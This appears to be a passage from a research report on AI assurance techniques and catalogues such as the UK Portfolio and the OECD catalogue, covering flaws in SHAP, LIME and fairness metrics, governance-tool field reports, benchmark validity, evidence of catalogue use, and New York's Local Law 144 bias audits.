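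A dishonest developer can also manipulate both methods. They give the model artificial inputs, so the developer can build a model that recognises such inputs and behaves well only on them. Kaye and Dixon describe an early attack of this sort on SHAP and LIME as useful, because it showed that the methods did not fulfil their stated purpose.

Users' misunderstanding of a technique makes the problem worse. In a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools, many could not accurately describe what the SHAP values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. An HR manager with no statistical training is unlikely to understand the values better.

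Both methods can help developers decide what to test. A developer who sees an unexpected value for "women's football team" can delete the phrase from a few hundred CVs and see how the scores change. That test provides the evidence of bias. The criticism is stronger when people treat the explanation itself as proof of how a complex model works. Kaye and Dixon also cite the argument that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should whenever possible use models simple enough to understand directly. The supplier can do this, but a company that has already bought the system can't.

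### Faults that appeared in use

A careful reader could find the problems above without applying the methods to a real system, but other faults emerge only when an organisation uses a tool. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared governance tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore and concluded that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may not appear until people use them. Kaye's field reports for the World Privacy Forum give examples from two of these countries.

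Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal agencies have had to complete for automated decision systems since April 2019. Agencies get points for their answers, for example if the system uses personal data, and a higher total brings stricter requirements. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, interviewed two officials who oversee it. They said that IT departments had often completed the early assessments. A computer scientist may know what data a system uses but have little idea how it affects refugees, for example. The officials said that quality improved when agencies also involved lawyers and subject specialists.

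Nobody could have measured this effect from the blank form, because the quality of an assessment depends on who completes it. Other weaknesses were easier to foresee. For example, a reader could have noticed that the original questions did not require an analysis of how a system affects different populations, including by gender and age, which the officials began to require in 2023.

William Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer, learned more from one of these analyses than from the usual published assessments. The analysis covered a system for sorting applications to a youth work programme, and it helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. They could not have learned this from a total score. The evidence that assessments have improved is weaker, since it comes from officials judging their own programme.

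Chile's tool was an AI procurement template that public bodies had to use for about a year from December 2022. It required suppliers to analyse their systems for bias and document the results. The detailed guidance had the buyer, not the supplier, choose suitable fairness metrics, and the requirements stressed that the metrics themselves needed to be evaluated. This provision is unusually good because it makes someone responsible for whether the metrics are valid.

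The social security agency, SUSESO, used the template to buy a model for managing medical-leave claims and an audit of another model it used for mental-health claims. A second report in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) is based largely on interviews with Moya, the official who managed both projects. Moya said the template gave too much weight to price and competition, and too little to a supplier's experience with data protection, bias and transparency. A buyer can read the weights in advance, but their effect depends on the bids. Ethical criteria with a small weight can still decide the contract if all the bidders ask similar prices, but can become irrelevant if one bid is very cheap.

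Moya also found no guidance in the template on how staff should use a model's output. This mattered because people could use good fairness results to argue for removing human decision-makers altogether. A fairness test may show that errors fall evenly on men and women, but it doesn't show that the errors are rare or harmless. At SUSESO, a wrong refusal can leave someone on a low income without wages during sick leave. Inspecting the metric would not have revealed this problem, because the fault lies in what people inferred from the measurement.

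Moya also credited the template with forcing suppliers to analyse the impact of their systems and persuading colleagues in other departments to take such questions seriously. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that many potential suppliers, including large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical concepts and requirements, so the team working on the requirements had to write guides and invest in training. Chile revoked the template in December 2023 to adapt it to a new procurement law, and the guidance that followed is voluntary.

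Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022 to let companies test their own systems and demonstrate claims about performance, as Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains. Singapore later ran a pilot on testing generative AI applications. According to TechNode Global, participants found that the risks often depended on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and that it was hard to narrow down the tests for a particular situation. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. A general toolkit can't contain every relevant test, because its makers don't know who will use it or for what.

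### Language models and agents

Test validity is an even bigger problem for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Developers often evaluate them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), a post on the OECD's website, describes an emerging consensus that such evaluations fall short. It cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, for the finding that current techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. The post doesn't necessarily represent the OECD's official views, though Tiedrich led a university group that contributed to the OECD catalogue.

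A benchmark may not measure what it claims if the model was trained on some of its questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 400 of them were in the model's training data. If the model answers all 400 correctly and gets 60% of the other 600 right, its score is 76%. A buyer with new questions should expect 60%. The buyer can't correct the score without knowing which questions were in the training data, and the developer may not know either.

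Another reason is that the test environment can differ from real use. For example, the CV-screening supplier might add an agent that arranges interviews. In the supplier's tests, invented candidates reply promptly and choose one of the times on offer, but real candidates may ask to bring an interpreter, reply from a different address, or accept a time and then change their minds. A high score in those tests is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will work with real candidates.

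Tests of single steps can also be misleading. If an agent performs each step correctly 95% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. An agent that notices its mistakes could do much better. Either way, "95% accurate" would be a poor description of the agent's performance on whole tasks, which the supplier would have to test directly.

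Even a sound benchmark may not test the claim a practitioner needs to check. For example, a supplier might report that its language model rarely agrees with offensive stereotypes, but the model could still score CVs unfairly without stating an opinion about anyone. Results may also not carry over to users outside the West. Kaye and Dixon note that the Singaporean catalogue *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* describes existing tests as tending to be Western-centric.

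Older metrics are also being used in this field. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* (2025) compares favourable outcomes between groups for prompt templates, the reusable instructions that developers give to a language model. It applies when the model classifies text, for example by sorting CVs into "interview" and "reject". The test covers the model and the template together, so the result may no longer hold if the supplier rewrites the template. To check claim (e), that everything stays true after an update, the manager would need to know about changes to the template as well as the model.

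Tiedrich argues that better evaluations would help people judge when to rely on AI and give policymakers firmer evidence. Until then, the employer can avoid some of these problems by testing a system on its own data, which come from the relevant applicants and don't include old benchmark questions. In June 2026 the OECD listed a cloud platform for evaluating AI systems on private data. The manager can run a test on such a platform but still has to choose what to measure.

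### Whether catalogue entries give a warning

Fifteen entries in the OECD catalogue featured methods that Kaye and Dixon criticise. Three were fairness toolkits with links to the four-fifths rule: AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and BlackBoxAuditing. The other 12 concerned SHAP, LIME or related techniques. This count slightly overstates the problem, because it includes methods with different purposes. Data Shapley, for example, estimates how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance, according to its OECD entry, so the objections to using SHAP to explain individual decisions don't automatically apply to it.

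The OECD responded quickly. By January 2024 Karine Perset, who led its work on AI governance, had told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool. She said the OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with tools and would take suggestions for adversarial testing of SHAP and LIME. Dixon, who criticised the catalogue, had helped create it and wanted it to succeed.

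Two years later, the entries barely reflected the exchange. In February 2026 the OECD's entry for SHAP called it "a theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models" and mentioned none of the criticisms. It also displayed 18,717 citations and 11,500 GitHub stars. Displaying these numbers could do harm, because some data scientists already trusted SHAP for its popularity. Many of the citations may also come from papers that criticise the method.

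In December 2025, the OECD's entry for AI Fairness 360 was no more informative. It recommended the toolkit for fields including finance, healthcare and education, but didn't mention the four-fifths threshold or its origin in American employment law. Nobody had contributed a use case. Every entry, including these two, carries the OECD's disclaimer that it has not vetted the contents, so the disclaimer doesn't show readers which entries have known faults.

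The catalogue's format allows warnings. The OECD's entry for a fairness checklist states that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness". Some toolmakers also warn their users. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, cautions that "common usage does not imply correct usage" and gives the four-fifths rule as an example of a very common misuse. An editor could start improving a catalogue entry by copying such warnings from the tool's documentation.

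The Portfolio does somewhat better on SHAP. The limitations section of Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* notes that the calculations take a lot of computation, the results can be very sensitive to the input data, and the values are usually approximations. Elsewhere, Nvidia concedes that the explanation of "why" a model made a decision "is not causal". This is probably the most important caveat for a bank that has to tell a customer how to qualify for a loan, but the limitations section omits it. The case study also presents faster hardware as the answer to the first problem, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in that answer because it sells the hardware.

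Since a missing warning doesn't prove that a technique measures what it claims, the HR manager needs to check the technique before paying for it. The simplest way is to imagine a system for which the claim is false and ask whether the technique would detect that. For claim (b), the manager could give a prospective auditor the invented results for 200 women and 200 men, without saying what is wrong with them. An auditor who reports only the ratio of 0.90, without asking who was qualified, has missed the 32 rejected women.

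Repeating a measurement is also easy. Kaye and Dixon cite an audit of two commercial systems that claimed to predict job applicants' personalities. The auditors found "substantial instability" and concluded that neither system was a valid test. The manager can ask for the same CVs to be analysed twice. If the results differ, the manager can reject the analysis without investigating further, though consistent results could still be wrong.

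## Evidence on whether practitioners know and use the catalogues

A warning in a catalogue entry can only help people who open the catalogue. The HR manager in the example starts at the Portfolio's search page, but a real manager might start with a web search, the supplier's brochure or a call to a lawyer. There is little public evidence on how many practitioners use the Portfolio or the OECD catalogue.

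### Traces of the two catalogues in public

Web searches in 2026 for the Portfolio's page views, downloads, freedom-of-information replies and official evaluations found no figures. Searches for the OECD catalogue found no usage figures specific to it. The searches did not directly cover freedom-of-information sites or procurement documents, so they could have missed an official reply about visitor numbers or a tender that cites the Portfolio. DSIT states on its page who the Portfolio is for, but not how many of those people have used it.

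The closest figure to a count of the catalogue's users is for the whole OECD.AI website. The OECD (2024) reported to its governing council that the site had more than 50,000 monthly users in mid-2023. Besides the catalogue, the site includes a database of more than a thousand national AI policies, a monitor of AI incidents, and data on research, investment and jobs. The catalogue would have had about 500 monthly users if 1% of the site's visitors opened it, and about 10,000 if 20% did. Traffic to the site had also grown by 350% in a year, but ChatGPT launched during that year and interest in AI was rising generally.

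The OECD's *Tool use cases* page displayed 20 user-submitted cases in April 2026, though the full collection may be larger. None of the 20 summaries mentions anyone finding a tool through the catalogue. Several come from organisations describing their own products. The British Standards Institution describes the readiness assessments it offers for the EU's AI Act, and the company 2021.AI presents its own governance platform. Others are closer to a user's experience. In one, a software developer found errors in a healthcare model with Google's What-If Tool, which is evidence that someone used the tool but not that they used the catalogue.

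It is easier to show that some people know the catalogues exist. Burges Salmon summarised the Portfolio on its blog soon after the launch, and *Portfolio of AI assurances techniques* (James, 2024) lists it on an online hub for sharing resources. The EU and the United States cited the OECD catalogue in a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI. Announcements by Holistic AI and Enzai show that sellers know the catalogues too, and Enzai gave its readers reasons to use the Portfolio. Advertising is the best-documented use of either catalogue, although both were intended to help buyers.

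Sorted by the four meanings of guiding a choice, the direct evidence looks like this:

| Meaning | The Portfolio | The OECD catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners know it exists | Some lawyers and sellers do; no figure for people with systems to check | Some sellers and policymakers do; no figure for people with systems to check |
| They consult it | No figures found | Visitors to the whole website only |
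| They choose differently because of it | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Their systems are better checked | No evidence found | No evidence found |

Companies may be using the catalogues even though the cells are empty. A company that finds its auditor through the Portfolio has no reason to announce it, so hundreds could have done this without leaving a public record. Website operators can normally count visits and record searches, so DSIT and the OECD could probably answer at least part of the second question with little effort.

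*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which DSIT published 17 months after the Portfolio opened, says that many organisations struggled to identify which frameworks, standards and legal requirements applied to them. It proposes an AI Assurance Platform, a "one-stop-shop" that would include the Portfolio. It lists the Portfolio among the steps already taken to improve understanding, but gives no figures for its use. Such figures would have helped DSIT plan what to do next, because the struggling organisations may never have heard of the Portfolio, or they may have searched it and found nothing helpful. Publicity would be a sensible response to the first problem, but if the problem was the second, it would only bring in more people who found nothing helpful.

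The OECD also calls its catalogue a one-stop shop, and by early 2024 the catalogue had over 700 tools. Yet some governments that had adopted the OECD's principles said they had difficulty translating them into practical measures and asked for more detailed guidance. This only weakly suggests that the catalogue had not met the need, because governments aren't its main audience.

### What 1,347 business leaders recognised

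The largest relevant survey is about terminology. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, and on 30 interviews with leaders in HR, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. Houghton and King did the research at DG Cities for the UK government, which wanted to know how businesses understood the language of AI assurance and whether they would value a tool for translating it. An employee of the polling company YouGov did additional analysis.

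The respondents' familiarity with individual techniques varied enormously:

| Technique | Share familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards | 37% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | 35% |

Businesses used the most familiar techniques long before they had AI. Almost any manager has seen a risk assessment, perhaps for a new supplier, and could call the term familiar without knowing how to assess a CV-screening system. Houghton and King also note that respondents recognised terms from established business processes. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence of familiarity with AI assurance. The 62% for bias audits is more informative because the term is less common elsewhere. It suggests that more than a third of business leaders would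 not know to search for the technique the HR manager needs most.

Even people who recognise a term may misunderstand it. Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings, and some explained the differences. They tended to see an audit as a check on compliance with high-level principles, not on how a system performs. But the bias audit in the government's guide measures how a recruitment system affects different groups of candidates. A leader could therefore sincerely report being familiar with bias audits while thinking of a review of company policies.

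Similarly, respondents associated testing with development, and one described it as "upfront i.e. prior to release of a tool". But DSIT's table of techniques marks performance testing for live operation as well as development. An HR manager who thought of testing as the supplier's job before the sale would have no plan for checking claim (e), that the system still works properly after an update.

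Houghton and King's survey measures awareness, the weakest of the four meanings, and measures it for techniques rather than catalogues. They report no figures for how many respondents had commissioned a bias audit or read a model card, and they do not report asking whether anyone had heard of the Portfolio or the OECD catalogue.

#### The 44% who felt comfortable

DSIT reports that only 44% of "survey respondents" were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with UK regulations. Houghton and King's account indicates that the question was for leaders whose organisations already used AI, although DSIT's wording could be taken to mean all 1,347 respondents. Houghton and King don't say how many of these leaders there were.

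The three main reasons given for the lack of comfort were limited understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of AI assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance more broadly (48%). These add up to 150%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one reason, and each figure is a share of people rather than of reasons.

It is also unclear whether all the leaders were asked for reasons or only those who did not say they were comfortable about compliance. If 1,000 leaders answered the compliance question and 440 said they were comfortable, then 500 of the 1,000 cited limited understanding of techniques on the first reading, and 280 of the remaining 560 did on the second. The second reading makes more sense, since comfortable leaders would have no discomfort to explain, but the wording in the summary allows either. The full "sector deep dive" report might settle the matter, but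 the web page for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* lists only one annex from DG Cities, the summary.

On either reading, plenty of leaders felt they didn't understand the techniques, which fits the lack of knowledge and skills in CDEI's 2022 survey.

#### Why the survey cannot show the Portfolio's effect

Houghton and King published their results a year after CDEI launched the Portfolio. Neither the 62% for bias audits nor the 35% for red teaming shows whether the Portfolio was working, because we don't know what the figures would have been without it. If 55% of leaders would have known of bias audits anyway, the Portfolio could account for at most 7 percentage points, and if 62% would have known, it made no difference to this figure.

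CDEI's small 2022 survey can't serve as the missing baseline because it didn't measure familiarity with each technique. Even with a good baseline, a rise in familiarity could have other explanations. In early 2024 the government also published its *Introduction to AI assurance* and guidance on buying and using AI for recruitment. The AI Standards Hub offered online courses on assurance, and AI was widely covered in the news. A leader might have learned about bias audits in 2024 from any of these.

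Comparing leaders who had used the Portfolio with those who had not would be a little better, but the two groups probably differed from the start. People who seek out a government catalogue of assurance techniques are likely to know more about assurance already, so they could have been more familiar with bias audits before they opened the Portfolio.

#### Names and formats

One practical lesson from the survey for people who run catalogues is about the catalogues' names. Asked which term they preferred for the processes that ensure AI works and is used as intended, 30% of the 1,347 respondents chose "AI governance", 20% "AI quality assurance" and 13% "AI risk management". Only 10% chose "AI assurance", and 7% "tools for trustworthy AI". The last two are almost exactly the terms in the titles of the Portfolio and the OECD catalogue. People may not search for the term they prefer, but managers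 who think in terms of governance could easily fail to find a catalogue of assurance techniques, or not realise that it is for them.

The interviews help explain these preferences. One interviewee from a bank said that "AI risk management" felt right because managing risk was already a large part of the bank's work, and called "AI assurance" "too woolly". Catalogue editors could add the more popular terms to their pages as search terms, which would take very little work and would not require anyone to agree on a single name.

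Houghton and King also asked about the format of the proposed terminology tool. Among respondents, 26% chose an interactive tool based on regulatory principles, 21% a glossary, and 21% a tool linked to the stages of AI development. This is weak support for the Portfolio's filter by principle, because the lead is small, nearly three-quarters of respondents didn't choose that format, and the question was about looking up terms. Someone might prefer to learn terminology through the principles but want to search for an audit by price or by the access it requires.

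Some leaders also worried that if a central government tool named specific assurance techniques, firms might think those techniques were compulsory. The same worry applies to catalogues. DSIT's disclaimer that a Portfolio entry is not an endorsement doesn't quite address it, because a firm can believe the government requires bias audits without believing it endorses any particular auditor.

### What happens when organisations adopt a toolkit

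There is more research on individual toolkits than on catalogues. That research gives some idea of how people find a tool and what happens afterwards, but it can't show whether they use a catalogue.

*Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), states that there is "little evidence" of wide use for any of the tools in the OECD catalogue. It also notes a lack of empirical research on organisations that use such toolkits. This limited evidence doesn't establish that the tools go unused. The paper resulted from an online workshop that RAi UK held in April 2025 for people from government, public services, industry and research.

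The participants suggested many reasons for slow adoption. Potential users may not know where to look or what questions to ask when they get there. They see many toolkits that seem to have similar aims, with no standard measures for comparing them. Some fear that a toolkit will soon be out of date, and small firms may struggle to justify the cost. Even a suitable tool may not fit the software and procedures a team already uses, and it may be unclear whose job it is to keep using it.

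The white paper describes one possible result as "decision paralysis", in which people face so many options that they choose none. If this is common, adding entries to a catalogue could make it less useful. The HR manager might be able to choose among three bias audits but give up when faced with thirty. Nobody at the workshop appears to have tested this by giving people lists of different lengths. Many of the named contributors build or study toolkits, and the white paper doesn't record how many agreed with each point, so its contents are best treated as informed suggestions.

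RAi UK also found that users' feedback rarely reaches the people who make toolkits, or that users can't tell what became of it. It reports that most toolkits begin with their makers' wish to advance responsible AI, with little input from users. This may partly explain why catalogues contain many tools for which nobody has submitted an independent use case.

#### Eight weeks with a pack of cards

One project presented at the workshop followed people while they used a tool. Researchers from the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick worked with Kainos, a technology company, on a pack of cards about responsible innovation. The cards cover 16 topics, each with questions to consider and prompts for action. The researchers assessed what Kainos's delivery managers already knew, introduced the cards, and then surveyed the managers weekly for eight weeks as they used the cards in their projects.

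The managers generally liked the cards. They said the questions helped their teams reflect and prompted them to ask whether AI was right for a particular job. Handling physical cards seemed to engage people more than discussing the same points in the abstract. The main obstacles were the extra time and uncertainty about how clients would react.

Weekly surveys are better evidence of use than a single question about familiarity, because people have less time to forget what they did. But RAi UK's summary gives neither the number of managers who took part nor a comparison with similar projects that didn't use the cards. The researchers also brought the cards to the managers, so the managers didn't pick them from a catalogue.

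Fraunhofer reported at the workshop that some assessments had been based on its 2021 catalogue, which is the clearest example of anyone using a catalogue for its intended purpose. The white paper doesn't give the number of assessments or describe their results. This catalogue is much closer to an audit procedure than to a searchable collection, so its use is weak evidence that people would consult the Portfolio.

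#### Four years of the Data Ethics Canvas

The most detailed study of a tool in everyday use concerns the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions about where data comes from, whom a project affects, what harm it could do and how to reduce that harm. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, first published it in 2017, and the OECD catalogue lists it.

The ODI counted 3,525 downloads of the Canvas in 2024. Neither the Portfolio nor the OECD catalogue seems to publish a comparable figure. The count is still hard to interpret, because someone may download the Canvas several times and never use it, or download it once and lead a workshop for thirty people. The ODI's licence also lets anyone copy and adapt the Canvas, so the count misses some users.

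For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 users of the Canvas between January and April 2025 to find out what they did with it. They recruited interviewees by contacting ODI staff, asking each interviewee for further names, and searching online for people who had written about the Canvas. Seven of the 22 worked for the ODI. Most of the 22 championed the Canvas in their organisations, and many were consultants or trainers who helped others to use it. The sample was unlikely to include people who had downloaded the Canvas and lost interest.

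Most interviewees used the Canvas in workshops with colleagues. They valued its brevity, and one said that a "playbook" was off-putting because it was called a book. Some used the Canvas to justify awkward questions. When people asked why a team was raising ethical concerns, one interviewee would point to the Canvas and say, "We're not just making this stuff up". An HR manager could similarly use a government catalogue to persuade a reluctant director that bias audits are normal practice. The catalogue would then influence whether the company did an audit without helping anyone choose which one.

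Two interviewees also said the Canvas had helped to stop a project by showing it was too risky. Five said it had allowed projects to go ahead, because people realised they could deal with their concerns. Others used the results in a risk register, in advice to senior managers or in a consultant's recommendations. These accounts are evidence for the third meaning, a changed decision, and they are stronger than any evidence available for the two catalogues.

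The study has serious limits, though. Interviewees spoke from memory, and nobody had formally evaluated whether the Canvas led to change. Workshop leaders often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the discussion afterwards. When a project went ahead after a workshop, the interviews can't show whether it had become safer or the team had talked itself out of a justified worry. Two of the three researchers worked part-time for the ODI, which helped them gain interviewees' trust but may have discouraged criticism. The researchers acknowledge this, and that their interviewees were probably enthusiasts.

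The study also suggests that the tool was only part of the cause. Several interviewees said that workshops of one to three hours were too short for a proper assessment. Better results depended on somebody who adapted the questions to the project and had enough authority to act on the answers. One interviewee complained that the Canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". People in two organisations used the Canvas as the basis for procedures with compulsory follow-up, which seems a more dependable way to bring about change than relying on each team to remember.

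Several interviewees who worked on AI were unsure whether the Canvas covered their concerns. One pointed out that it had nothing on environmental effects. Others expected to need additional tools, and two spoke of building an "arsenal" of them. These people were in effect assembling small private catalogues of tools they knew from experience. They may be the practitioners most interested in assurance but have little need for a public catalogue, except as a source of new ideas.

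#### How people find their tools

Worth and colleagues don't report anyone discovering the Canvas through the OECD catalogue. Many of the uses they describe involved a consultant, a trainer or an enthusiastic colleague, much as researchers introduced the cards at Kainos. This suggests that people often learn of tools from other people, but the methods of both studies may exaggerate the pattern. Researchers who recruit through the ODI tend to meet people connected to it, and someone who found the Canvas alone through a search would be much harder to trace.

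If practitioners usually find techniques through personal recommendation, a catalogue could still matter by informing the people who make the recommendations. A consultant might search the Portfolio once and then suggest the same bias audit to twenty clients. A survey of those clients would not show this influence, because they might never have heard of the Portfolio, and a count of page views would show the consultant only as a single visitor.

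Worth and colleagues note that earlier studies of ethics frameworks have usually measured immediate results, such as how much participants learned, after a single use of a tool in an experiment. Such studies can show that a tool is understandable, but not that a busy team would use it again.

Singapore's pilot on testing generative AI applications came closer to the HR manager's problem, because organisations had to choose suitable tests for real applications with the help of specialist testers. They had difficulty narrowing down the tests, which suggests that choosing is hard for experts as well as beginners. The testers presumably knew plenty of methods already, and a longer list would not have shown them which ones suited the application. Their difficulty doesn't show where they found the candidate tests, however, so it isn't evidence that a catalogue helped or failed to help.

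## How law, buyers, suppliers and existing procedures shape the choice

The testers in Singapore's pilot had to narrow down a long list of methods. An employer in New York City that screens applicants with software has less to decide, because a local law specifies the technique it must use. Elsewhere, a supplier, a risk department or an outside auditor may well have chosen the technique before anyone consults a catalogue.

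### A law that names one technique

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers to complete a bias audit no more than a year before using an automated tool for hiring or promotion, and to notify candidates of its use, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law.

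*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law also specifies the calculation, a ratio of selection rates that the auditor must report for each sex and racial group. The employer then publishes a summary on its website. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 meets the audit requirement as fully as one with a ratio of 1.0.

If the HR manager's company hired in New York, the audit required by law would therefore provide evidence on claim (a), on selection rates, but none on claim (b), on equally qualified candidates, or claim (d), on appeals. Because the audit is yearly, it would also give only weak support to claim (e), on updates. The law also does not require figures on disability, pregnancy or age. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that attributes this omission, and the law's definition of a hiring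 tool, to industry lobbying.

Even when the law names a technique, the auditor still has to decide how to apply it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In the earlier example, the ratio was 1.0 after the system's screening and 0.67 after the recruiter's choices, so two auditors could report different figures and both follow the law.

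Some auditors do more than the legal minimum. The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) add governance and risk assessment to the calculation that the New York law requires, on the grounds that a purely mathematical view of bias misses too much. But an employer that wants the least demanding lawful audit can hire a different auditor.

### How many employers complied

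Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues found 19 audits in the first six months. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a February 2024 Cornell University study found that 18 of 391 employers, about 5%, had published one. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

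Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Companies for which they found no audit may still have complied with the law, because some tracking software only stores applications, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test.

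Wright and colleagues, whose study Gerchick and colleagues summarise, coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published no audit and an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law, judged that its tool fell outside the law, or had no such tool. The searches probably also missed some audits. The city keeps no public collection of them, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking. They noticed that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

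In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The difference is strong evidence that DCWP's checks were poor, though it doesn't show that 17 companies broke the law, because one company may account for several instances and some instances may turn out not to be violations.

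DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the inaccurate reviews. DCWP had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Job applicants could rarely help by complaining, because many did not know that a tool had screened them.

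This may change. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has committed to adopting most of them. DCI Consulting and DLA Piper both expect stricter enforcement, but neither is neutral, since DCI sells bias audits and DLA Piper sells legal advice. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

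### What the published audits establish

Most of the published results look good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios from 13 audit reports, and 96% exceeded 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This may be because the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or because employers with worse figures decided that the law did not apply to them. Nobody can rule out the second explanation from the published audits alone.

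Missing data are a further problem. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues show that acceptable published ratios could often fall below 0.8 if these people were counted. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants state their sex, and the tool selects 90 of the 300 women and 100 of the 300 men in this group. The auditor would correctly calculate a ratio of 0.90. If the other 400 are 200 women, of whom the tool selects 20, and 200 men, of whom it selects 60, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is only 0.69.

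Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that use test data, combine data in unclear ways, or rely on measures that don't match how employers use the tools. The auditors Groves and colleagues studied described difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors pick the most flattering figures.

A legislature can also prohibit the harm without naming a technique. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, ban the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Unlike New York's audit requirement, a ban like this gives an employer a reason to care about the result of a check. But the employer still has to work out which technique would reveal discrimination.

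Local Law 144 has influenced choices outside New York. FairNow, Holistic AI and BABL AI all have entries in the Portfolio for audits designed around it. DSIT cites a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, which suggests that more British buyers of assurance are looking to the New York law and the EU's AI Act when they seek services. A British recruiter could easily end up buying a New York audit because that is what is on sale, even though British law has different requirements.

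### What buyers take on trust

The HR manager in the example bought a system, and many buyers depend on what the supplier tells them. The best figures on this come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. About 100 regulated firms completed it. The Chinese news site Phoenix summarised the results, from a report in the *Financial Times*, in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026):

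| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The AI systems that firms considered most important and that came from third parties | 53% |
| Firms that relied mainly on the supplier's assurances for third-party systems | 81% |
| Firms that said they understood those systems in depth | 24% |

The second and third figures add up to 105%, so if every firm answered both questions, at least 5% gave both answers. A bank can understand a system well and still rely on the supplier's promises about it. The firms were describing themselves, and few would want to tell their regulator that they don't understand their own systems, so 24% may be too high. With only about 100 firms, small differences between percentages mean little, but the gap between 81% and 24% is too large for that to matter much. The figures reached this report through a newspaper and a translation, and the exact wording of the questions could affect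 how to read them.

Reliance on other companies' systems was already common in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of firms' uses of AI came from third parties, and that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The 2024 figure for third-party uses covers all uses of AI, while the 53% in 2026 covers only the most important systems, so the two don't show whether dependence has grown.

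A buyer that relies on a supplier's assurances lets the supplier choose the technique. The supplier may choose well, because it knows the model and can run tests that an outsider can't. But it also benefits from a good result, and it may have tested claims that the buyer doesn't need. An HR department probably knows less about what it has bought than a bank does, because banks have specialist staff and a regulator asking questions. In 2022, CDEI found that many recruiters assumed their suppliers had done the checks, which is consistent with this, though the sample was small.

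Buying separate assurance doesn't always solve the problem. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, of which 225 were AI developers and only 84 specialised in assurance. DSIT suggests that developers do so much of this work partly because they have information about their models that independent firms struggle to get. Before signing a contract, the HR manager could ask the supplier to agree in writing to give notice of updates, allow tests with invented CVs and provide the data needed to compare selection rates. The supplier has much less reason to agree once the company has signed.

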